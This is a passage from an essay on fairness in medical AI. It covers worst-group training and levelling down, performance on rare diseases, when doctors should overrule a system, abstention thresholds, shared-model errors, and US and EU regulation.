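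The procedure is sensible, but the example is questionable. A referral centre already sees more of these patients, so they would have more influence on a model trained on its records even without extra weight. An undiagnosed patient may well go to the community hospital first. Hospitals that buy a finished model must also accept the weights its developer chose.

Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, uses Harsanyi's theorem to argue that anyone who cares about both accuracy and fairness should judge a model by a weighted sum of the value she places on each. This would settle the form of the calculation, but Kinney leaves the weights to moral argument. A strict floor does not fit a weighted sum, because no improvement on rare cases could make up for falling just below it. A committee would therefore have to decide whether to set a floor,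 as well as where.

Patients could make some of these choices themselves. Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, describes a *Nature Medicine* commentary in which the ethicist Kathleen Creel and her co-authors argue that clinical AI should put the patient's own values first when weighing risks. This is feasible for decisions about one patient, such as whether a 2% chance of a serious disease justifies another test. But patients can't each choose their own $\lambda$, because they all share the same model, and extra weight for one condition can change the answers that other patients get.

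### What the methods have achieved

Sagawa and colleagues tested worst-group training on non-medical data. In one task, a network classified photographs of celebrities by whether they had blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures showed blond men. Average-loss training reached 94.8% accuracy overall but 41.1% in the worst-served group. Worst-group training at first also gave 41.1%, because the network classified every training picture correctly and no group had any loss left to reduce. When the researchers added a strong penalty that prevented such a close fit, accuracy in the worst-served group rose to 86.7%, while overall accuracy fell to 93.5%.

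Early results in medicine were less encouraging. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) compared nine methods on two large collections of X-rays, with patients grouped by age, sex and ethnicity. No method did better for the worst-served group than simply balancing the groups during training. The methods designed to equalise error rates did so by making the model worse for every group.

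More recent results are better but uneven. In *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025), Lee, Puyol-Anton and colleagues trained models to outline parts of the heart on MRI scans. They deliberately made the training data severely imbalanced, with 4,221 White people and 15 Black people. The scores below measure how well the model's outline overlaps with an expert's, and 1 is a perfect match.

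| Training method | White subjects | Black subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 0.896 | 0.846 |
| Oversampling | 0.894 | 0.891 |
| Weighting by group size | 0.891 | 0.831 |
| Worst-group training | 0.893 | 0.865 |

Oversampling almost closed the gap, and the loss to White subjects was small enough to be due to chance. Weighting by group size worsened results for both groups, although in theory it should act much like oversampling. Oversampling did not help when tested on 84 patients at a London hospital. The ordinary model already had almost no gap there, scoring 0.886 for White patients and 0.879 for Black patients, and oversampling lowered these scores slightly to 0.885 and 0.872.

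*Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (Johnny, Guda and colleagues, 2026) covers an even smaller group. Its training data for recognising lung disease on CT scans included only five women with squamous cell cancer. The paper uses a score that is high only if a model finds most cases and raises few false alarms. For women with this cancer, the score was 0.46 with focal loss and 0.64 with the paper's version of worst-group training. Average scores across all the conditions also rose, from 0.76 to 0.82 for women and from 0.80 to 0.81 for men. But the result for women with squamous cell cancer depended heavily on one setting, which controls how close the group weights stay to equal. Their score fell to about 0.33 when the setting was lower and 0.32 when it was higher, both below the score with focal loss.

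Kurian and colleagues tried to reduce differences in error rates across age, race and sex at the same time. At each step, their program finds the group whose sick patients get the lowest scores and the group whose healthy patients get the highest, and adds a penalty for both. Their measure of inequality, which is zero when error rates are equal, fell from 0.354 to 0.226 on eye scans and from 0.254 to 0.127 on chest X-rays. The measure of how well the models rank sick patients above healthy ones fell by only 0.006 and 0.007. Standard worst-group training reduced inequality less, to 0.323 and 0.163, and lowered the ranking measure slightly more.

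Kurian and colleagues report inequality as a ratio between the worst-served and best-served groups, which would also improve if the model did worse for the best-served group. These improvements may therefore have harmed other patients more than it appears.

### Closing a gap by making people worse off

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) use "levelling down" to describe closing a gap between groups by making results worse for the group served better. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cancers in Black patients than in white patients. Developers could first reclassify some borderline Black patients as high risk, which would catch more cancers but also lead to some needless scans. If a gap remained, they could close it by reclassifying some white patients as low risk. This would leave more white patients with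 undetected cancer without helping any Black patients.

Developers can produce this result without intending it. If they require equal sensitivity and otherwise maximize accuracy, the program makes whichever changes reduce accuracy least. Reclassifying borderline patients reduces it least, and each further change reduces it more. Suppose that moving a group's sensitivity by $d$ points loses $d^2$ units of accuracy. Closing a 20-point gap by raising only the worse-served group's sensitivity would lose 400 units, while raising that group's by 10 points and lowering the other's by 10 would lose 200.

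Mittelstadt and colleagues found that two popular fairness toolkits raised performance for one group and lowered it for the other in this way on standard non-medical datasets. They add that researchers often report only the size of the gap, which hides the losses. The rare-case performance gap can hide losses too. A model that got 60% of both common and rare cases right would have no gap, although B does better on both.

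Mittelstadt and colleagues object to levelling down, in which some people lose and nobody gains. Switching from A to B is not levelling down, because 50 rare-case patients gain from it. They recommend a minimum standard for every group instead of equality. A hospital that required at least 60% sensitivity for each condition would choose B, and would have no reason to make anyone worse off to narrow the gap. The minimum may still reduce accuracy elsewhere, often through more false alarms, and somebody has to decide where to set it.

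In 2025, Sabuncu, Wang and Nguyen proposed instead that developers maximise accuracy within each subgroup. A hospital that could use A for its common cases and B for its rare ones would make only 525 errors among 10,000 patients, fewer than with either model alone. It could do something like this for groups it can recognise in advance, such as women, older patients or people with a known genotype, but not for an undiagnosed disease, because it would have to know who had the disease before choosing a model. The proposal also does not settle what to do when one model must serve everyone and the subgroups' interests conflict.

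### Gains that cost no other patient anything

Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing a model in which no group can do better without another doing worse. Until developers reach that point, rare-case patients can gain without loss to others, so the philosophical dispute about adding up benefits does not arise.

Lee and colleagues found such a gain in their heart scans by looking for the cause of the gap. Earlier work had traced much of it to differences in the parts of the image outside the heart, so they used one model to locate the heart and a second to outline it on a cropped image. At the London hospital, cropping raised the score from 0.886 to 0.917 for White patients and from 0.879 to 0.903 for Black patients. Adding oversampling raised the scores to 0.928 and 0.920. The hospital sample was small, but the result shows that a gap between groups does not prove that helping one group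 must harm the other.

It is often hard to know whether a model could do better for a group of patients. Worst-group training can concentrate on patients whose tests contain too little information for further training to help much. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares each group's loss with an estimate of the lowest loss it could achieve, and calls the difference excess loss. Suppose one group has a loss of 0.60 and could reach 0.55, while another has a loss of 0.40 and could reach 0.10. Worst-group training would concentrate on the first group, although the second has more to gain, with an excess loss of 0.30 compared with 0.05.

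On breast scans, their method reduced the worst group's loss to 1.05, compared with 2.44 to 3.69 for three rival methods that also handle patients who have had different tests. Its accuracy in the worst-served group was 62.2%, slightly lower than the best rival's 64.5%. On a national health survey, ordinary worst-group training did better when it used only the information all the groups had in common.

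A group with no excess loss may still get very poor care, for instance if its disease looks exactly like a common one in the available data. Those patients need a new test, and the lack of excess loss shows only that more training would not help them.

When neither better data nor a better model is available, the choice between A and B is a trade-off. Utilitarians, supporters of the priority view and supporters of limited aggregation may choose differently from one another, depending on what each patient stands to lose.

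### Groups too small to measure

A group's average can also hide patients within the group whom the model serves badly. Tian, Park and colleagues (2026), in *DuetMoE*, address this in models that outline organs and areas for treatment on scans. One of their methods gives extra weight to the patients with the highest losses within each group. When the extra weight is small, this is roughly the same as minimising

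$$\text{mean loss} + \sqrt{2\rho}\;\sigma$$

for each group, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the patients' losses and $\rho$ limits how unequal the weights can be. Across their experiments, the score that three-quarters of patients exceed rose by up to 11.5 points over the strongest rival.

Dividing patients into smaller groups is another way to find those a model fails, but small groups are hard to train on. In one of Sagawa and colleagues' experiments with bird photographs, the smallest group had only 56 training pictures. Accuracy for that group was 15.4 points lower on new pictures than on the training pictures, compared with a drop of 1.0 point for the largest group. The researchers tried to correct for this by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the size of the group and $C$ is a constant the developer sets, so the smallest groups get the largest additions.

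Estimates of what a small group could achieve are also unreliable. Konti and colleagues subtract a margin for uncertainty from each estimate. For a Swiss hospital with 123 patients, this lowered the estimate from 0.237 to 0.027, which made the hospital appear to have far more room for improvement.

Sometimes there are no patients to measure. Johnny and colleagues report that every method they tried failed to detect COVID-19 at one of four hospitals, and they suggest that its scanner was different. But their data summary lists no COVID-19 patients from that hospital among the scans used for validation. We would expect any method to score near zero with no cases to find.

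Testing a model on a handful of patients gives only a rough estimate of its sensitivity. If it correctly diagnoses seven of ten patients with a rare condition, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. To measure a sensitivity of 70% to within five percentage points, researchers need about 320 patients. For a condition that affects one person in 10,000, that means finding every case among 3.2 million people. Training the model requires more patients still, because researchers cannot test it on the patients they trained it on.

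Somebody must also confirm each diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues report that a radiologist checked 1,200 X-ray reports that a program had labelled as showing nothing abnormal, and found the label right only 64.1% of the time. The labels were least reliable for patients over 80, for whom the models also did badly. Azhir and colleagues estimate that keeping separate statistics for rare groups might take two to five times as much computer memory, a negligible expense compared with training. Finding the patients and checking their diagnoses is likely to cost far more.

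Developers have little commercial reason to pay for training on the patients served worst if buyers compare only average accuracy, which rare conditions barely affect. Hospitals could change that by asking for separate results for these patients. *One Size Fits None* (2025) found performance gaps between subgroups on three clinical tasks, which overall scores often hid, and recommends reporting results by subgroup. It also calls for removing barriers that keep some patients out of clinical research, since their absence makes the data worse.

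Who bears the burden depends on the remedy. If a hospital switches from A to B, patients with common conditions suffer 99 more errors. If a health service funds better data instead, accuracy for those patients need not fall, but the money can't be spent on other care. If finding and confirming each case costs £1,000, testing a model on 320 patients per disease would cost £320,000 for one disease and £1.6 billion for 5,000. Money would not be enough for the rarest diseases. A country of 60 million people has only about 60 patients with a disease that affects one person in a million, so researchers would have to pool records from several countries just to learn how often the model is right.

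## What is owed to a patient whom the system does not fit?

No matter how developers train a model, it will fit some patients badly. Doctors who use it have to decide when to disregard its answer, usually before anyone knows whether the answer is right.

The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then we learn that he has just broken his leg. The formula takes no account of broken legs because they are rare, but any sensible person would expect him to stay at home.

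A broken leg works well as an exception because it is easy for anyone to confirm and almost conclusive by itself. Few medical facts are both. The young woman's Bactrim prescription was easy to confirm but, on its own, was weak evidence of a drug reaction. A doctor who treated every recent prescription as conclusive would follow many false leads.

Meehl also warned that clinicians find too many "broken leg" exceptions. If they may overrule a formula whenever a case seems special, many cases will seem special, and the mistaken exceptions can outnumber the real ones.

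### Formulas and clinicians compared

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) covers 136 studies in which clinicians and formulas predicted the same outcomes, from medical diagnoses to parole violations. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the two were about equal in another 64, and the clinicians were clearly more accurate in eight. Those eight had nothing obvious in common. In the most careful comparisons in mental health, statistical methods were about 13% more accurate.

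In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula used and more, and the formula never used more information than they had. In one of them, from 1943, counsellors predicted students' college grades after reading their files and interviewing them. A formula that used only an aptitude score and school grades was about as accurate for women and more accurate for men.

These studies compare average accuracy, so they can easily miss a clinician's skill at handling exceptions. Suppose 1% of patients have the equivalent of a broken leg, and a doctor handles all of them perfectly but follows the formula for everyone else. She would beat the formula by at most one percentage point. Grove and Meehl counted a study as a tie unless the difference was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60%, so they would normally count her result as a tie. There is strong evidence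 that clinicians shouldn't trust a general impression over a good formula, but much weaker evidence on whether they can recognise a real exception.

### When doctors overrule AI

Recent experiments with AI have produced similar results. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked 13 ear doctors, from professors to junior trainees, to diagnose 100 images. Three months later the doctors diagnosed the same images again with the AI's answer in front of them. A doctor's first diagnosis had differed from the AI's in 499 readings. The doctors accepted the AI's answer in 395 of these and were right 96% of the time, but in the 104 where they rejected it, they were right 32% of the time.

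The AI was wrong about only five of the 100 images, so at least 55 of the 104 rejections went against correct advice. The doctors would have been right in 95% of readings if they had copied the AI every time, compared with the 90% they achieved. Experience helped somewhat. Professors were right in 11 of the 26 cases where they rejected the AI's answer, and junior trainees in eight of 48.

However, the doctors in this experiment saw the same still image as the AI and knew nothing else about the patient, so it could not include a broken-leg case. The researchers had also dropped every image on which two experts disagreed, which probably removed many of the unusual ears. The results give doctors a good reason not to overrule an accurate system merely because they read the same image differently, but have little bearing on cases where the doctor knows something the system does not.

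In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a gullet condition that can lead to cancer, examiners disregarded correct AI advice and got the diagnosis wrong in 16% of cases. They changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one after correct advice in only 8%.

Doctors also make the opposite mistake. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 physicians treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. The labels were worthless, because 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians could have discovered this, since they saw each result right after deciding whether to give the drug. They still gave it to 89% of the "sensitive" patients and only 56% of the others, and at the end they judged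 it more effective in the first group. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the first group would recover but only 48% of the second.

Withholding the drug also kept the physicians from seeing the evidence that would have corrected them. A real hospital could make the same mistake with patients whom a system wrongly rates as unlikely to benefit. The experiment was artificial, though, because the physicians knew nothing about each patient except the label.

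Studies have produced mixed results on how well doctors resist bad advice from AI. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had just completed a 20-hour course on AI. Even after this training, those who received ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors reasoned significantly worse than those who received error-free suggestions. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a convincing explanation for a wrong answer. Medical students deferred to the wrong answers more often.

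For rare diseases, the evidence so far favours considering the AI's suggestions. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists diagnosed cases before seeing an AI's suggestions. They then corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial errors, though they sometimes replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. The suggestions were particularly valuable for rare diseases, which doctors diagnosed least reliably on their own. Ignoring the AI whenever a case looks rare could therefore harm patients, even if the doctor means to protect them.

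Physicians are sometimes clearly right to overrule an AI. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians followed guidelines 50.5% of the time alone and 70.0% after reading an AI's recommendations. One of them rejected the AI's advice to start a thyroid hormone before a test had confirmed the diagnosis. The physician only had to know that the test should come first, which took no special insight into the patient.

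By August 2026 some doctors were questioning whether human oversight of medical AI helps. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports on an opinion piece in the medical journal *JAMA* that said keeping humans in the loop may lead to worse outcomes. The head of the American Medical Association replied that physicians have to be in the loop. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%. According to epocrates, a reference service for doctors, the model alone scored 92%.

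epocrates also reports a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. Collaboration improved results when the people were better than the model, and worsened them when the model was better. A hospital may contain both situations. In the earlier example, model A did better than unaided doctors on common cases and worse on rare ones. Those doctors should defer to A on common cases and trust themselves on rare ones, but first they have to tell which kind of case they are looking at.

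Doctors' disagreements with a system could help reveal groups of patients whom it fails. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) notes that clinicians override between 46% and 96% of computer alerts about medication, depending on the study. Hospitals usually blame this on too many poor alerts. The paper argues that each override contains information about what a doctor preferred for a particular patient, and that developers should train on it. Developers would also need to check what happened to the patients afterwards, because if most overrides are mistaken, as they were for the ear images, a system that copied them would get worse.

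### A right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, turn the broken-leg problem into a claim that a person can make against whoever uses the system. They argue that a decision-maker should not presume a rule suits a particular person, even if the rule is very accurate. She must first take care to exclude the possibility that they are an exception, and the more harm the decision could do, the more care she must take.

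Cen and Raghavan propose three factors for judging whether a decision-maker has done enough. Individualisation is how much of the relevant information about the person the rule uses. Uncertainty is what remains unknown, only some of which more information could remove. Harm determines how much individualisation the decision needs and how much uncertainty is acceptable. To show why individualisation isn't enough, they imagine officials who must decide whether to confine a newborn for life because he might one day commit murder. Even a rule that used every fact available at his birth would leave far too much unknown.

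The right does not guarantee a correct answer, so a careful decision can turn out wrong without violating it. A judge who sentenced people by tossing a coin would violate it even when the sentence happened to be fair. On this account, the lack of a warning about the young woman does not by itself show that anyone wronged her. She would have a complaint if the hospital had taken the lack of a warning as reassuring without asking whether the system had been trained on data from patients like her.

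Cen and Raghavan developed the idea largely with courts, lenders and employers in mind, and it is harder to apply in medicine. An unsure judge can lean towards bail, because the defendant bears most of the harm of a mistaken refusal. An unsure doctor can harm the patient either by treating her or by sending her home. Uncertainty is a reason for the doctor to be careful, but the doctor has to compare the two harms to know which way to lean.

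Making exceptions can also harm patients. Suppose the hospital lets doctors replace model A's answer whenever a patient seems unusual. They recognise half of the hospital's 100 rare-case patients and diagnose all 50 correctly. A would have been right about 10 of those anyway, so the gain is 40 correct diagnoses. But the doctors also mistake 2% of the 9,900 common-case patients for exceptions and misdiagnose them. A had been right about 95% of those 198 people, so 188 of them lose a correct diagnosis. The losses would equal the gains if the doctors made this mistake with only about 42 common-case patients, or one in 235. More such mistakes would be acceptable if a missed rare condition did more harm than a common error. At 2%, it would have to do nearly five times as much harm for the gains to match the losses.

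This is a serious objection to letting doctors replace the answer on a hunch. It has less force against Cen and Raghavan's request for consideration in proportion to the harm. If the doctors respond to an apparent exception by ordering another test, the 198 common-case patients have a needless test but keep their correct diagnoses. Finding 40 more people with a dangerous disease is worth those needless tests if the test is a cheap blood test, but it may not be if the test is a heart biopsy.

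Cen and Raghavan also consider the interests of other patients. In the procedure they outline, a person first shows that the decision-maker neglected one of the three factors. The decision-maker can answer that doing better would have required excessive resources or disproportionately harmed others. The person can then propose an alternative that avoids those problems. A hospital could win such a dispute, but not by citing its average accuracy.

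### When the system declines to answer

A hospital can build some of this caution into the system through abstention, where the system passes a case to a human or to further tests instead of answering. The usual method is a confidence threshold, like the one in Kesmen and colleagues' interview system. A higher threshold makes the answers more accurate but leaves more patients without an answer. The table uses invented figures to show how this might work for model A.

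| Threshold | Patients answered | Accuracy on those patients | Common-case patients passed on | Rare-case patients passed on | Rare-case patients answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 94.3% | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Medium | 9,000 | 97.7% | 940 | 60 | 30 |
| High | 7,000 | 99.4% | 2,915 | 85 | 10 |

At the medium threshold, the system refers 9% of common-case patients and 60% of rare-case patients. If a specialist sees them all and correctly diagnoses 70% of the rare cases, she adds 42 correct diagnoses to the system's 10. The total for rare cases is then 52, compared with 20 when the system diagnosed everyone.

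Without a specialist, only those 10 remain. Abstention spares 50 rare-case patients a wrong answer, but it denies 10 others a correct one, and most people with the condition leave without an answer. The improved accuracy of 97.7% benefits almost entirely people with common conditions. A lack of specialists is a realistic worry. Yi and colleagues cite a finding that 64% of African countries have fewer than one ear, nose and throat specialist per million people.

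Raising the threshold further has limited benefit. The high threshold sends 2,000 more people to the specialist, and only 25 of them have the rare condition. If she can't see that many, the patients with the rare condition wait behind people whom the system could have diagnosed. Ten patients with the rare condition still get a confident wrong answer, because their findings look just like those of a common disease. A threshold can also only select among the correct answers a model already has, and it may have few for the rarest diseases.

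Human experts sometimes abstain too. In a 1928 study of parole in Illinois that Grove and Meehl describe, psychiatrists made no prediction for a sizeable share of prisoners, while a simple count of favourable factors gave a prediction for everyone. Grove and Meehl left some such comparisons out of their analysis because experts who skip the hardest cases may look more accurate than they are. Buyers of medical AI should be equally wary of an accuracy figure that covers only the patients for whom the system made a prediction.

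*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* tests a variant in which a second model hides the first one's doubtful predictions from clinicians. The study simulated the clinicians, and one rule for their behaviour drew on evidence that real clinicians accept alerts more readily for patients who are over 65, take at least five medicines or have at least five chronic conditions. A healthy 23-year-old meets none of these criteria, so even if the warning system had raised an alarm about the young woman, her doctors might have been slower to believe it than one about an older patient.

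### The same mistake everywhere

A patient who doubts a diagnosis can ask another doctor, and doctors tend to make different mistakes. Cen and Raghavan point out that software lacks this variety when many organisations use the same program. A hiring algorithm that underrates someone can do so for every job she applies for.

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman argue that it is wrong to shut a person out of a whole range of opportunities for no good reason, as can happen when many decisions rely on the same algorithm or on several algorithms built from the same data. They do not think that one arbitrary decision by one employer is a special moral concern. They suggest that decision-makers could break the pattern of exclusion by introducing some randomness.

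Suppose each of the 100 rare-case patients visits three hospitals. If all three use model A and it always gives the same answer for the same findings, it misses the same 80 patients each time. If the hospitals use three different models, each of which also misses 80% but independently of the others, only about 51 patients go undiagnosed everywhere:

$$100 \times 0.8^3 \approx 51$$

Both situations produce 240 wrong answers, so average accuracy is identical. They differ only in whether the mistakes repeatedly affect the same people. Real models would help less than this, because a case that is difficult for one is usually difficult for the others.

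The argument is also weaker in medicine than in hiring. A job applicant needs only one employer to say yes, but a patient with two conflicting diagnoses still needs somebody to work out which is right. And if one model is better than the rest, telling some hospitals to use a worse one for the sake of variety would harm their patients.

An easier way to get some variety is to run several models on the same patient and show the doctor where they disagree, as Fard and colleagues suggest in their N-of-1 proposal. If the models disagree, the answer depends partly on choices the developers made, and the doctor has good reason to look again. Doctors would have seen such disagreement over many of the ovarian tumours in Barreñada and colleagues' study, where equally good models gave the same woman very different risks. Agreement offers only limited reassurance, because models trained on the same hospital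 records share the gaps in those records. If none of them had learned about Bactrim, they would all have missed the young woman's reaction. Doctors might also come to ignore frequent warnings of disagreement, as they already ignore many medication alerts.

### What the law requires

American law regulates many diagnostic systems as medical devices. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises doctors, provided the doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses scans doesn't qualify for the exemption. In non-binding draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA advised manufacturers of AI devices to report performance for subgroups of patients, such as those defined by sex, age or race.

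A separate federal rule, section 92.210, bars hospitals and others that receive federal health funding from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools". Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* explains that these include paper flowcharts for triage as well as software. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use such traits as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination. In October 2025, a court struck down the wider regulation only where it extended sex discrimination to gender identity, and HHS's *Notice of Vacatur* (2026) confirms that the rest remains in force. The American College of Radiology has warned that cuts and reorganisation at the health department make future enforcement uncertain.

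Rarity is not a protected trait. Some people with rare diseases could rely on the ban on disability discrimination, but that is little help to a patient whose disease nobody has yet recognised.

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. Explicit consent is one of the exceptions, but a person who consents can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. Organisations must also disclose that they make such decisions and explain the logic involved. Most medical AI advises a doctor, so Article 22 often doesn't apply. However, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily, and a doctor who approved every AI diagnosis without looking might raise the same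 issue. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that they still had to go through the legislative process.

The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices. Developers must examine their data for bias and tell hospitals, where appropriate, how well a system performs for specific groups. They must also design the system so that the people who oversee it can disregard its answers and stay alert to the risk of relying on them too much. The experiments by Vinas and colleagues suggest that this last requirement will be hard to meet.

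None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, postponed them. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Emergency triage systems are on the stand-alone list, and patients they help to sort will have a right to an explanation. The Act gives no such right to a patient whose diagnosis comes from AI in a medical device. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* says that the Commission may limit the Act where the law on medical devices already has similar requirements.

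The same amendment widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), so developers may find it simpler to test whether a system serves some groups worse. But neither the American nor the European rules specifically require results to be broken down by how rare a condition is. A hospital that wants to know how a system performs on rare diseases will usually have to ask for those figures before it signs the contract.
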